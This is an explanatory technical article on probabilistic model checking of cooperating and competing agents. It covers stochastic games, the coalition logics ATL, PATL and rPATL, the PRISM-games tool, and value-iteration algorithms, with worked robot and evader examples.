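# Probabilistic model checking of multi-agent systems that cooperate or compete

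## What does a probabilistic model checker work out about several agents?

Probabilistic model checking automatically calculates how a system that depends partly on chance can behave. The user writes a mathematical model of the system, listing the situations it can be in (its states) and the probabilities of moving between them, and expresses a property in a formal logic. A program called a model checker then works out whether the model has that property, or calculates a number, such as the probability that a message gets through within five attempts or the energy a robot can expect to use before it reaches its charger. When the model includes several agents, the answer depends on what each of them decides to do. The model checker may then work out the best chance a drone has of landing if every other aircraft behaves as badly as possible, or how well two robots can do if they plan together.

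Model checking without probabilities searches all the states a system can reach and reports whether anything forbidden can happen, which made it good at finding bugs in programs whose parts run side by side. Probabilistic model checking keeps the exhaustive search and also calculates probabilities. One branch of the field, statistical model checking, instead simulates the model many times, counts the outcomes and attaches statistical guarantees to the estimate. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey by the creators of the widely used model checker PRISM, finds that statistical model checking suits systems in which nobody has a choice to make and properties with a time limit.

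A simulation needs a rule for every decision, and its result holds only for that rule, whereas a model checker covers all the rules and returns the best or worst result. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, argues that the case for exhaustive analysis is stronger when there are more agents. In one of his examples, model checking exposed weaknesses in an energy management protocol when some participants acted selfishly. A simple incentive scheme eased the problem. Simulating only participants who kept to the protocol would not have revealed these weaknesses.

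The search is exhaustive only within the model, so a wrong probability or a missing action can make the answer wrong. Each search also covers only one size of system. In 2005 McIver and Morgan used probabilistic model checking to support a conjecture about the worst starting point for an algorithm that lets a network recover from faults by itself, but it took others more than ten years to prove it.

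### From one robot to two

The simplest model is the Markov chain, in which nobody decides anything and each state has fixed probabilities for the state that comes next. Take a robot one step from its goal. An attempt at the step succeeds with probability 0.8, leaves the robot where it is with probability 0.1, and destroys it with probability 0.1. Let p be the probability that it ever arrives. After a failed but harmless attempt the robot is back where it started, so its chance is p again:

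p = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × p + 0.1 × 0

So 0.9p = 0.8 and p = 8/9, about 0.889. A large model has one such equation for every state. Model checkers usually approximate the solution by value iteration, which starts from zero and repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations.

- x₀ = 0
- x₁ = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8
- x₂ = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88
- x₃ = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.888

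Each number xₖ is the probability of arriving within k attempts, so k rounds give the exact answer to a question with a deadline of k steps. Without a deadline, the answer is the limit, 8/9. Three rounds come within 0.001 of it, while an estimate from ten thousand simulated runs would typically be off by about 0.003.

A Markov decision process adds one decision-maker, who picks an action in each state; every action has its own probabilities. Suppose the robot can also take the step cautiously, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in place, unharmed. Given unlimited time it should always be cautious, because it then arrives with probability 1. With a single step left it should hurry, as 0.8 beats 0.5. With two steps left the model checker compares

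- hurrying now: 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88
- caution now: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

and keeps the larger number. The best plan is to be cautious, then hurry if that fails. With three steps left caution wins again, by 0.95 to 0.89. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, work with a somewhat larger case, a robot on a grid of three cells by two. In one cell it can try to go east, which works with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it is, or it can go southeast. One of the other cells is a hazard, and the model checker finds the largest probability of reaching the goal without ever entering it.

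Turn-based games model several agents by dividing the states among them. The agent that owns the current state picks the action. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a human operator sends a robot east or west. Once it knows the direction, the robot picks a slow or fast speed.

Agents that share a space seldom take strict turns. In a concurrent game they all choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choices, and the probabilities of the next state depend on the joint action, which consists of one action from each agent. If the players in rock-paper-scissors took turns, whoever went second would always win. When they choose at once and play until somebody wins a round, each player's best strategy is to pick each of the three options with probability 1/3, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*.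 Each player then has a probability of 1/2 of winning.

A turn-based game is a concurrent game in which at most one agent has a choice in each state. A Markov decision process is a turn-based game in which the same agent makes every choice, and a Markov chain is a Markov decision process in which that agent has only one action available in each state. All of these models assume that every agent sees the full current state, which real sensors do not always allow.

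### The parts of a concurrent game

The 2022 survey defines a concurrent game as a tuple of eight parts, (N, S, s̄, A, Δ, δ, AP, L), and illustrates it with two robots crossing the same row of three cells in opposite directions. Suppose the cells are numbered 1 to 3, with robot 1 starting in cell 1 and robot 2 in cell 3. Each robot can go forward or wait, and it stops for good when it reaches the far end. The parts are then as follows.

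- **N** is the set of agents (the literature calls them players). Here N = {1, 2}.
- **S** is a finite set of states. A state has to record everything that bears on what happens next, which here is the pair of positions, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states.
- **s̄** is the initial state, (1, 3).
- **A** is the set of joint actions, (A₁ ∪ {⊥}) × … × (Aₙ ∪ {⊥}). Each Aᵢ holds the actions of agent i, and ⊥ is an idle action for an agent with nothing to choose.
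- **Δ** gives the actions open in each state. In (1, 3) both robots can go forward or wait, which makes four joint actions. A robot that has arrived has only ⊥.
- **δ** gives, for a state and a joint action, the probabilities of the next state. If both robots head for the middle cell, they crash there with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.9 neither moves. So δ((1, 3), (forward, forward)) puts 0.1 on (2, 2) and 0.9 on (1, 3). If robot 2 waits, the game moves to (2, 3) with probability 1.
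- **AP** is a set of names for facts of interest, such as *crash*, *goal₁* and *goal₂*.
- **L** attaches those names to states. State (2, 2) carries *crash*, and (3, 1) carries both *goal₁* and *goal₂*.

The robots need to coordinate even in this small example. If both always try to move forward, they eventually crash with probability 1, and they crash within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If robot 2 waits once, both arrive safely in three steps. Robot 1 moves to the middle cell, the robots swap places (the survey's model lets them do this without crashing), and robot 2 moves to its goal.

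### Strategies, coalitions and objectives

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, based on everything that has happened so far. A memoryless strategy uses only the current state. If a single robot has to reach a target with no deadline, at least one of its best strategies is memoryless and uses no randomness. With a deadline, the robot may also need to know how many steps remain, as in the cautious-then-hurry plan, where it acts differently in the same state at different times. When agents choose simultaneously, they may also need to randomize, because an opponent can exploit a player who always picks rock.

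Once every agent has a strategy, only chance determines what happens. The probability of a particular run is the product, over its steps, of the probabilities with which the agents pick their actions and the probability of the transition that follows. If each robot in (1, 3) independently goes forward or waits with probability 0.5 each, they crash on the next step with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 and leave the state without a crash with probability 0.5. If they keep choosing this way until they crash or leave the state, the probability that they crash is 0.025/0.525, or 1/21.

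A coalition is a set of agents that choose their strategies together. To analyse one, a model checker reduces the game to two players, one choosing for the coalition and the other for all the remaining agents. It then computes the coalition's guaranteed value, the best the coalition can secure whatever the others do. In the logic for such questions, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ before the objective denotes the coalition C. If the coalition contains every agent, there is no opponent, and the game becomes a Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions. When agents have separate goals that do not directly conflict, the model checker can instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no agent can improve on by changing only its own.

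An objective assigns a number to every run, and the model checker computes the expected value of that number. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lists four common objectives: reachability and reward, each with or without a deadline of k steps. A reachability objective gives a run 1 if it enters a set of target states and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of reaching the target. It can also include a condition, such as not crashing on the way. A reward objective adds up numbers that the modeller has attached to states and joint actions, which may represent steps, energy or money. Without a deadline, it keeps adding until the run first enters the target, and it counts a run that never does so as infinite.

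For the robot that always hurries, with one unit of energy for each attempt, the four objectives come out like this:

| Objective | Deadline of 1, 2 or 3 steps | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability: probability of arriving | 0.8, 0.88, 0.888 | 8/9 |
| Reward: expected energy | 1, 1.1, 1.11 | infinite |

The infinite entry follows from the convention, because the robot fails to arrive with probability 1/9 and an infinite outcome with any positive probability makes the average infinite. If the robot were always unharmed after a failed attempt, which has probability 0.2, the expected energy e would satisfy e = 1 + 0.2e, which gives 1.25. Model checkers therefore search the graph of states for those from which arrival has probability 1 before they calculate such a reward.

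### Where the method came from and who uses it

Stochastic games are older than probabilistic model checking. Shapley introduced them in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) credits him with the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped that assumption and gave an algorithm that still converges. Researchers began studying turn-based games in the 1980s and 1990s.

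Probabilistic verification began with programs that run side by side, which often use random choices to break ties and are then hard to reason about by hand. In the 1980s computer scientists devised algorithms for computing the probability that a randomised program meets a specification in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. Work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release followed in 2001, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024) recount in *PRISM*, a talk for an award to the tool. PRISM-games, the extension for several agents, appeared in February 2012. It handled only turn-based games until version 3.0 added concurrent games and equilibria in 2020. Algorithms for concurrent games had already existed for some time, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that nobody had implemented them and tried them on real examples. Both tools are still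 in development, and the PRISM project released PRISM-games 3.2.2 in January 2026 and PRISM 4.11 in October 2026.

Early users studied randomised algorithms and network protocols. One analysis of how Bluetooth devices find each other built Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. Robotics applications have become more common in recent years, and the 2025 survey reports use in the field. Mobile robots in offices and care homes ran model checking on Markov decision processes inside their control software, and underwater vehicles collecting data from sensors did better with plans from a model checker than with existing hand-designed plans. The survey's examples with games are analyses of designs and threats, including attackers and defenders in a network, and cloud software that must cope with worst-case behaviour from its environment.

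## How does a logic state what agents can achieve?

When two robots share a floor, robot 1's success in reaching its goal depends on whether robot 2 helps, obstructs or pursues a goal of its own. A property must specify which of these is assumed before a model checker can test it. PRISM-games takes its properties in a logic called rPATL, which builds on two earlier logics. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) introduced an operator for what a coalition can bring about. Probabilistic ATL (PATL) added a bound on the probability of success, and rPATL added bounds on expected rewards.

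### The coalition operator

Older temporal logics let an engineer require that something happens on every run of a system, or on at least one. Neither kind of requirement can express what one part of a system can achieve when the other parts make their own decisions. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the example of a multiprocessor machine in which no processor may permanently lose access to a memory cell. An earlier specification required that, at every point in a run, there be some way to continue on which the processor eventually reads the cell. But that continuation might exist only if the other processors cooperate. The engineers needed the stronger property that the processor can get access no matter what the others do.

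ATL expresses this with the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ψ holds in a state if the agents in A have strategies, one each, that make ψ true on every run the other agents can still bring about. ψ describes a run, with one of these operators:

- X φ: φ holds in the next state.
- G φ: φ holds in every state from now on.
- φ₁ U φ₂: φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds in every state before it.
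- F φ: φ holds at some point (short for "true U φ").

Alur and colleagues define the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ through a game. In each round, a protagonist chooses moves for the agents in A, then an antagonist who knows those moves chooses for all the other agents. The formula holds if the protagonist has a strategy that always produces a run satisfying ψ. The operator means "on some run" if A contains every agent, because the antagonist then has nothing to choose, and "on every run" if A is empty.

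In their railway example, a train asks to enter a gate, and a controller grants, refuses or delays the request. A train with permission may enter or give up the permission. While the train is outside and has no permission, the four possible claims have the following truth values.

- ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G out is true, because the controller can refuse forever.
- ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ F in is false, because the train can decline to enter.
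- ⟨⟨train⟩⟩ F in is false, because the controller can keep refusing.
- ⟨⟨controller, train⟩⟩ F in is true.

Formulas can also be nested. To require that the controller always keeps its veto, an engineer writes ⟨⟨⟩⟩ G ((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G out). The outer empty coalition means the requirement applies to every run, and the inner claim must hold anew in each state where the train is out without a grant.

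In some games, ATL gives neither agent a strategy that guarantees the outcome it wants. Suppose two agents each pick one of two moves at the same time, and p becomes true if the moves match. Agent 1 cannot enforce p, because whichever move it picks, agent 2 could pick the other one. Agent 2 cannot prevent p, because agent 1 could match its move. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ X p and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ X ¬p are both false, and ATL cannot express that agent 1 can guarantee an even chance of p.

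### A bound on the probability

*Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm* (Chen and Lu, 2007) introduced PATL, in which both the transitions and the agents' choices can be random. In the notation that later became usual, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] holds if coalition A has a strategy that gives ψ a probability of at least q whatever the other agents do. In the matching game, agent 1 can choose its move by tossing a fair coin, which makes p true with probability 0.5 whatever agent 2 does, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [X p] holds. Agent 1 cannot guarantee more than 0.5, because agent 2 can toss a coin too. PATL itself is still in use, for example in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which works with a version in which every "until" has a deadline.

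The definition requires a single strategy that meets the bound, but in some games agents can only get arbitrarily close to it. In one such game, robot 1 has to get through a doorway, and robot 2 can slam the door once. At each step robot 1 waits or dashes, while robot 2 holds the door or slams it. A slam during a dash crushes robot 1. A slam while robot 1 waits jams the door open, after which robot 1 can walk through. If robot 1 dashes with probability 0.01 at each step, it gets through with probability at least 0.99, and smaller dash probabilities bring this arbitrarily close to 1. However, robot 1 cannot guarantee exactly 1. If it never dashes, robot 2 can hold the door forever. If it ever dashes with positive probability, robot 2 can slam at the first such step. The guaranteed value is therefore 1, but ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≥1 [F through] is false.

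This matters when an algorithm computes the value and compares it with the bound. Chen and Lu's procedure tests whether the value is strictly above q even for a formula with ≥, so it gives the wrong answer for the coin game at q = 0.5. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' test accepts equality, which is right for the coin game but wrong for the doorway at q = 1. Both tests give the answer the definition requires whenever the value and the bound differ. A user can avoid the problem by asking for the value itself, with Pmax=? in place of P≥q.

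### Rewards and the grammar of rPATL

*Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Chen, Forejt and colleagues, 2013) added an operator R for expected rewards and defined the resulting logic, rPATL, for turn-based games. In 2020 Kwiatkowska and colleagues extended rPATL to concurrent games and to agents with separate goals. In the table, C is a coalition, r is a set of rewards that the modeller has attached to states and joint actions, and ∼ is <, ≤, ≥ or >.

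| State formula | Holds in a state if |
|---|---|
| a | the state carries the label a, such as *crash* |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold there |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ and φ₂ both hold there |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P∼q [ψ] | C can keep the probability of ψ within the bound ∼q, whatever the others do |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R{r}∼x [ρ] | C can keep the expected reward within the bound ∼x, whatever the others do |
| ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩ max∼x (θ₁ + θ₂) | C and C′ have a welfare-optimal equilibrium in which their two results add up to a total within the bound ∼x |

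Inside P, the run formula ψ is X φ, φ₁ U φ₂, or φ₁ U≤k φ₂, where the last sets a deadline of k steps. Inside R, the term ρ is I=k, C≤k or F φ and determines which rewards are counted. In the last row, C and C′ together include every agent, and θ₁ and θ₂ are either two probabilities or two expected rewards. When the values are costs, the user writes min to get the equilibrium with the smallest total.

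The P formula with a lower bound has this precise meaning:

there is a strategy σ₁ for C such that, for every strategy σ₂ of the other agents, the probability of ψ under σ₁ and σ₂ is at least q.

Because "there is" comes before "every", this is a worst-case guarantee. The opponents may know the coalition's strategy, including its probabilities, when they choose their own. Unlike the antagonist in ATL, they do not see which move the coalition has drawn in the current step, so tossing a coin helps agent 1 in the matching game. The definition also treats the coalition as a single player whose members can draw their moves together. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) object in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* that agents who cannot communicate privately often cannot do this.

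In ATL, a coalition may be unable to guarantee an outcome even though its opponents are unable to prevent it. This no longer happens with probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that in these games the highest probability of ψ that a coalition C can guarantee always equals the lowest to which its opponents can hold it, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ψ] and ⟨⟨everyone else⟩⟩ Pmin=? [ψ] have the same value.

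In a small turn-based game from Chen and colleagues, that number depends strongly on C. Player 1 moves first and can send the play to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Player 2 can pass it on to player 3 or hold it up, and player 3 can finish at the target or refuse. Players 1 and 3 can guarantee a probability of 0.5, since they succeed whenever the play skips player 2. Players 1 and 2 can guarantee only probability 0, because player 3 can always refuse. All three together can succeed with probability 1.

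### Formulas for two robots

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the logic with two robots, numbered 1 and 2, that move at the same time over a square grid, each towards its own goal cell. The following properties are typical.

- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [¬crash U≤10 goal₁]. Robot 1 can reach its goal within 10 steps and without a crash on the way, with probability at least 0.9, however robot 2 behaves.
- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤10 goal₁]. The model checker returns the highest such probability that robot 1 can guarantee.
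- ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ R{crashes}≤1.5 [F goal₂]. Whatever robot 1 does, robot 2 can keep its expected number of crashes before reaching its goal to 1.5 or fewer.
- ⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩ max≥2 (P[F goal₁] + P[¬crash U≤10 goal₂]). The robots have an equilibrium in which both reach their goals for certain, robot 2 within 10 steps and without a crash. Neither probability can exceed 1, so a total of 2 requires both to equal 1.
- ⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩ min=? (R{steps}[F goal₁] + R{steps}[F goal₂]). Each robot wants to arrive in as few steps as possible, and the model checker returns the smallest total in equilibrium. For two robots that have to pass each other in a row of three cells, it is 2 + 3 = 5, because one of them has to wait for a step.
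- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥0.75 [F ⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩ min≤5 (R{steps}[F goal₁] + R{steps}[F goal₂])]. Working as a team, the robots can get, with probability at least 0.75, to a state from which the total in the previous formula is 5 or less.

A model checker evaluates the last of these from the inside out. It first finds all the states where the equilibrium formula holds, then solves an ordinary reachability problem with those states as the target. Once the robots reach one of these states, they choose new strategies and are no longer bound by the ones they chose as a team. Probabilistic strategy logic, a related but more expressive logic, names strategies so that a formula can refer to the same one again.

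The agents inside the brackets are always the ones trying to meet the bound, even when the bound is bad for them, so it is easy to name the wrong coalition in a nested formula. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ R{steps}≥10 [F goal₂]] as the maximum probability with which robot 1 can get to a state where robot 2 should expect to need at least 10 steps. By the definition, however, the inner formula holds wherever robot 2 can make its own journey last that long, which it can usually do by wandering about. To express that robot 1 can hold robot 2 up for at least 10 steps, the inner coalition has to be ⟨⟨1⟩⟩.

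In PRISM-games, the query for robot 1 is `<<robot1>> Pmax=? [ !"crash" U<=10 "goal1" ]`. One example in the tool's manual page, *Property Specification*, could mislead readers in a similar way. The comment above it describes a maximum probability, but the formula uses Pmin, so the tool computes a minimum.

### Which rewards count, and what if the goal never comes?

The three forms of ρ can give very different results for the same rewards. In one example, the two robots in the row of three cells both always go forward, the wreck stays in the middle cell after a crash, and the crashed state has a reward of 1.

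- I=10 takes the reward of the state at step 10 alone. Its expected value is the probability that the robots have crashed by then, about 0.65.
- C≤10 adds up the rewards over the first 10 steps, from step 0 to step 9. The result is about 3.49, the expected number of those steps that the robots spend as a wreck. A modeller who wants to count crashes has to attach the reward to something that happens once per crash.
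- F goal₁ adds up rewards until robot 1 first reaches its goal. Here the result is infinite, because robot 1 never arrives.

The expected energy for the single robot that always hurries is infinite because, by the usual convention, a run that misses the goal counts as infinite. Chen and colleagues give two alternatives. Counting the energy such a run has accumulated gives an expected energy of 10/9, about 1.11, and counting the run as zero gives 80/81, about 0.99.

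Each convention suits a different purpose. Chen and colleagues choose infinity for the time an algorithm takes to finish, since a run that never finishes should not count as fast. They suggest the accumulated total for resources, which a system uses up whether or not it finishes. Zero suits rewards that a designer uses to encourage good behaviour and then maximises, because under the infinite convention agents could earn an unlimited reward by never finishing. Zero is a poor choice for a quantity to be minimised, because a robot could get the best score by staying where it started.

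Kwiatkowska and colleagues kept only the infinite convention in their extended logic, partly because no algorithms existed for the alternatives when agents have separate goals. As of 2026, He and Parker still use it. This convention makes a reward bound stricter than it looks. For example, the formula that limits robot 2 to 1.5 expected crashes is false if robot 1 can, with any positive probability, stop robot 2 from arriving, even if the two never collide. For turn-based games, PRISM-games also accepts bounds on the long-run average reward per step, which need no goal.

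### Hostile partner, shared goal or separate goals

The row of three cells is small enough to work out by hand how the choice of coalition changes the answer. We extend the earlier model with the rule that neither robot can enter a cell where the other is standing still. The table gives the results for deadlines of 2 and 3 steps.

| Query | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤k goal₁] | 0 | 0 |
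| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤k goal₁] | 1 | 1 |
| ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤k (goal₁ ∧ goal₂)] | 0 | 1 |
| ⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩ max=? (P[¬crash U≤k goal₁] + P[¬crash U≤k goal₂]) | 1 | 2 |

With ⟨⟨1⟩⟩, robot 2 is an opponent. It can park in cell 3 forever, so robot 1 can guarantee nothing. Robot 2 would miss its own goal by doing this, but the formula does not include that goal. This pessimistic result is useful if robot 2 might be broken or under an attacker's control, but it is far too low as a forecast for two robots from the same warehouse.

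With ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩, the probability of achieving the same objective rises from 0 to 1. Robot 2 now aims only to help robot 1 arrive, so it waits for a step and then swaps places. For both journeys to count, the user has to put both goals into the formula. The result is then the probability that both robots arrive, which is 1 with 3 steps but 0 with 2, even though one robot could have arrived by then.

With ⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩, each robot has its own objective, and the answer is the total of their values at an equilibrium. With 3 steps, both robots arrive. With 2 steps, only the robot that goes first arrives, so the total is 1. The other could not arrive in time even if it refused to make way, so it has no reason to change its strategy. There are two such equilibria, one for each order of passing, and both have the same total.

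## How is a coalition's guaranteed result computed?

To answer a query such as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F goal], a model checker reduces the model to a two-player game and then runs value iteration. Each update must account for the opponent's choices, and how it does so depends on whether the players move in turn or at the same time.

### Merging the agents into two players

In the merged game, player 1 represents the coalition and player 2 represents all the remaining agents. The states and transition probabilities stay the same as in the original game. In a turn-based game, only the ownership of states changes, and player 1 takes over every state that belonged to a coalition member. In a concurrent game, each of player 1's actions combines one action from each member. If each guard in a coalition can watch any one of three exits, player 1 has 3 × 3 = 9 actions for two guards and 243 for five.

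When a coalition C wants to keep the probability of ψ low, C tries to minimise it while the other agents try to maximise it. To test ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≤q [ψ], Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the resulting probability and compare it with q.

### Turn-based games: a maximum or a minimum in each state

Let xₛᵏ be the highest probability with which player 1 can guarantee reaching the goal from state s within k steps. Parker calculates it as follows, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

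- xₛᵏ = 1 if s is a goal state.
- xₛᵏ = 0 if s is not a goal state and k = 0.
- xₛᵏ = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₛ′ᵏ⁻¹ if player 1 owns s.
- xₛᵏ = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₛ′ᵏ⁻¹ if player 2 owns s.

The sums run over all possible next states s′. If the formula also forbids crashing, the crash states keep the value 0 throughout.

The small game from Chen and colleagues illustrates the recursion. Player 1's best move sends the play to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Player 2 can pass it to player 3 or keep it, and player 3 can finish or refuse. For the coalition of players 1 and 3, the updates are x₁ = ½x₂ + ½x₃, x₂ = min(x₂, x₃) and x₃ = max(x₃, 1). Starting with all values at zero, the first round raises x₃ to 1 and the second raises x₁ to 0.5. Nothing changes after that, so the coalition can guarantee 0.5. For the coalition of players 1 and 2, player 2 maximizes and player 3 minimizes,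 so x₃ = min(x₃, 1) and all the values stay at 0.

In a turn-based game with no deadline, each player has a best strategy that picks one fixed action in each state. When all players follow such strategies, the game becomes a Markov chain whose value can be found by solving linear equations, so the value is rational whenever the transition probabilities are.

### Concurrent games: a small game in each state

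Suppose an evader and a guard each pick left or right at the same moment. If they pick different sides, the evader escapes. If they pick the same side, the guard catches the evader with probability 1/2, and otherwise they play another round. Let w be the current estimate of the evader's chance of eventually escaping, taken at the start of a round. The next table gives the evader's chance of escaping for each joint action.

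| | Guard picks left | Guard picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Evader picks left | w/2 | 1 |
| Evader picks right | 1 | w/2 |

A table like this is a matrix game, a one-shot game in which one player wants the number in the chosen cell to be large and the other wants it to be small. In a concurrent game, value iteration solves one matrix game per state in every round. If player 1 has actions a₁, …, aₗ and player 2 has actions b₁, …, bₘ, the entry in row i and column j is

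zᵢⱼ = Σ δ(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ))(s′) · xₛ′ᵏ⁻¹

which is the expected value of the next state if the players pick aᵢ and bⱼ. Player 1 has to find probabilities p₁, …, pₗ for its actions. The best ones solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

maximise v subject to

- p₁z₁ⱼ + … + pₗzₗⱼ ≥ v for every column j
- p₁ + … + pₗ = 1
- pᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

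Each constraint of the first kind covers one action of player 2. Mixed replies need no extra constraints because a mixture averages the results of single actions, so it cannot be worse for player 1 than the worst of those actions. Player 2 has a matching program that minimises v over probabilities for the columns. By the minimax theorem, both programs give the same v, called the value of the matrix game.

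For the evader, the constraints are p_L · w/2 + p_R ≥ v and p_L + p_R · w/2 ≥ v. Adding them gives 1 + w/2 ≥ 2v, so v can be at most 1/2 + w/4. The evader achieves this by picking each side with probability 1/2. The update is therefore v = 1/2 + w/4, and repeating it from zero gives

0, 0.5, 0.625, 0.656, 0.664, …

The sequence converges to the solution of v = 1/2 + v/4, which is v = 2/3. As in the one-robot case, the value after n iterations is also the exact answer for a deadline of n rounds.

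As in the matching game, the evader has to randomise to achieve this. If it follows a fixed plan, however complicated, and the guard knows that plan, its chance of ever escaping is 0.

A turn-based model of the same situation must let either the guard or the evader choose first. If the guard sees the evader's choice, it always matches it, so the update becomes v = w/2 and the evader's chance of escaping is 0. If the evader sees the guard's choice, it always picks the other side and escapes with probability 1. The true value always lies between the results of the two turn-based models, but here those results are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow it down. A designer who used only one of the models would conclude that the evader either never escapes or always does, depending on the model.

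Concurrent play can also make the result irrational, even when every probability in the model is a simple fraction. Suppose the guard never misses on the right, so a match there ends the game at once, while a match on the left still gives the evader an even chance of another round. If w is the current estimate, the evader should go left with probability 1/(2 − w/2), which is also the new estimate. The iterates are 0.5, 0.571, 0.583 and 0.585, and they converge to 2 − √2, about 0.586, but no finite number of iterations reaches it.

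### Expected rewards

For rewards, each round adds the reward of the current state and joint action to the expected value of the next state. The model checker again takes a maximum or minimum in a turn-based game and solves a matrix game in a concurrent one.

When rewards are added up until the players reach a goal, a run that never reaches it is usually assigned an infinite reward. If player 1 is maximising the reward, its expected total is therefore infinite in every state where it can keep the probability of reaching the goal below 1. The model checker identifies these states first, then computes the values of the others by iteration.

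Cycles without any reward cause a subtler problem. Suppose a parked robot wants to reach its goal with as little energy as possible. It can stay parked using no energy, or use 5 units to reach a slope and then coast to the goal using none. Its expected energy e must satisfy e = min(e, 5), which is true for any number up to 5. Value iteration from zero stops at 0, as if parking forever counted as reaching the goal. The right answer is 5, the largest finite solution.

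Chen and colleagues and Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the guaranteed result by running value iteration twice. The first run replaces every zero reward with some positive number γ. With γ = 2, parking for one step and coasting each have a reward of 2, so the estimates for the parked robot rise through 2, 4 and 6 to 7. The second run restores the true rewards and starts from the first run's final values, which are too high, and the estimate falls from 7 to 5. A larger γ tends to shorten the first run and lengthen the second.

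The other conventions for runs that miss the goal need different algorithms. If such a run keeps the total it has accumulated, the smallest solution is the right one once the states with infinite totals have been removed. If the run counts as zero, the best action can depend on how much the agent has collected so far. For example, a robot that has collected k units can either finish now or try for one more, with a probability of 0.1 of breaking down and losing everything. Trying has an expected total of 0.9(k + 1), which exceeds k when k is below 9. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a separate value for each combination of state and total so far, up to a limit beyond which the agent should maximise its chance of finishing. This limit can be exponentially large in the size of the model.

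Concurrent games with negative rewards need a further restriction, because mixing negative and positive rewards can make the estimates swing back and forth forever. Kwiatkowska and colleagues rule this out by requiring that play from any state with a negative reward is certain to end up either at the goal or in a state that it never leaves and that has no rewards.

### Why small changes do not mean a small error

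Value iteration rarely reaches the exact answer, so the program needs a rule for stopping. In 2013 Chen and colleagues stopped when no state's value changed by more than a chosen threshold between two rounds. In 2020 Kwiatkowska and colleagues based their rule on the largest relative change, and warned that this rule does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

An estimate can change very little between rounds while still being far from the true value. Suppose each attempt by a robot to reach its destination succeeds with probability 0.0001, destroys the robot with probability 0.0001 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot eventually arrives with probability 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0001, so a program that stops when the absolute change is below 0.001 reports 0.0001. A program that stops when the relative change is below 0.001 runs for about 900 rounds and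 reports 0.083.

A safer rule computes an upper bound alongside the lower one and stops when the two are close. For the robot that always hurries, starting the same update x = 0.8 + 0.1x from 1 instead of 0 gives upper bounds of 0.9, 0.89 and 0.889. After three rounds, the true probability must lie between 0.888 and 0.889.

However, the upper bound can get stuck if the robot may also wait where it is. The update is then x = max(0.8 + 0.1x, x), and an upper bound that starts at 1 never falls, because waiting is always valued at the last estimate. In a Markov decision process, the remedy is to merge each end component, a group of states in which the decision-maker can stay forever, into a single state and drop the moves that stay inside it. Here this removes waiting, and the upper bound falls to 8/9 again.

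### Stopping rules for turn-based games

*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) shows that merging fails when both players own states in the same end component. In a version of its example, player 2 chooses between sending the play to room A or room B. In each room, player 1 can leave or send the play back. Player 1 reaches its goal with probability 0.4 if it leaves A and 0.6 if it leaves B. Player 2 will always choose A, so player 1's chance is 0.4 at the start and in room A, but 0.6 in room B. Merging all three states would wrongly give them the same value.

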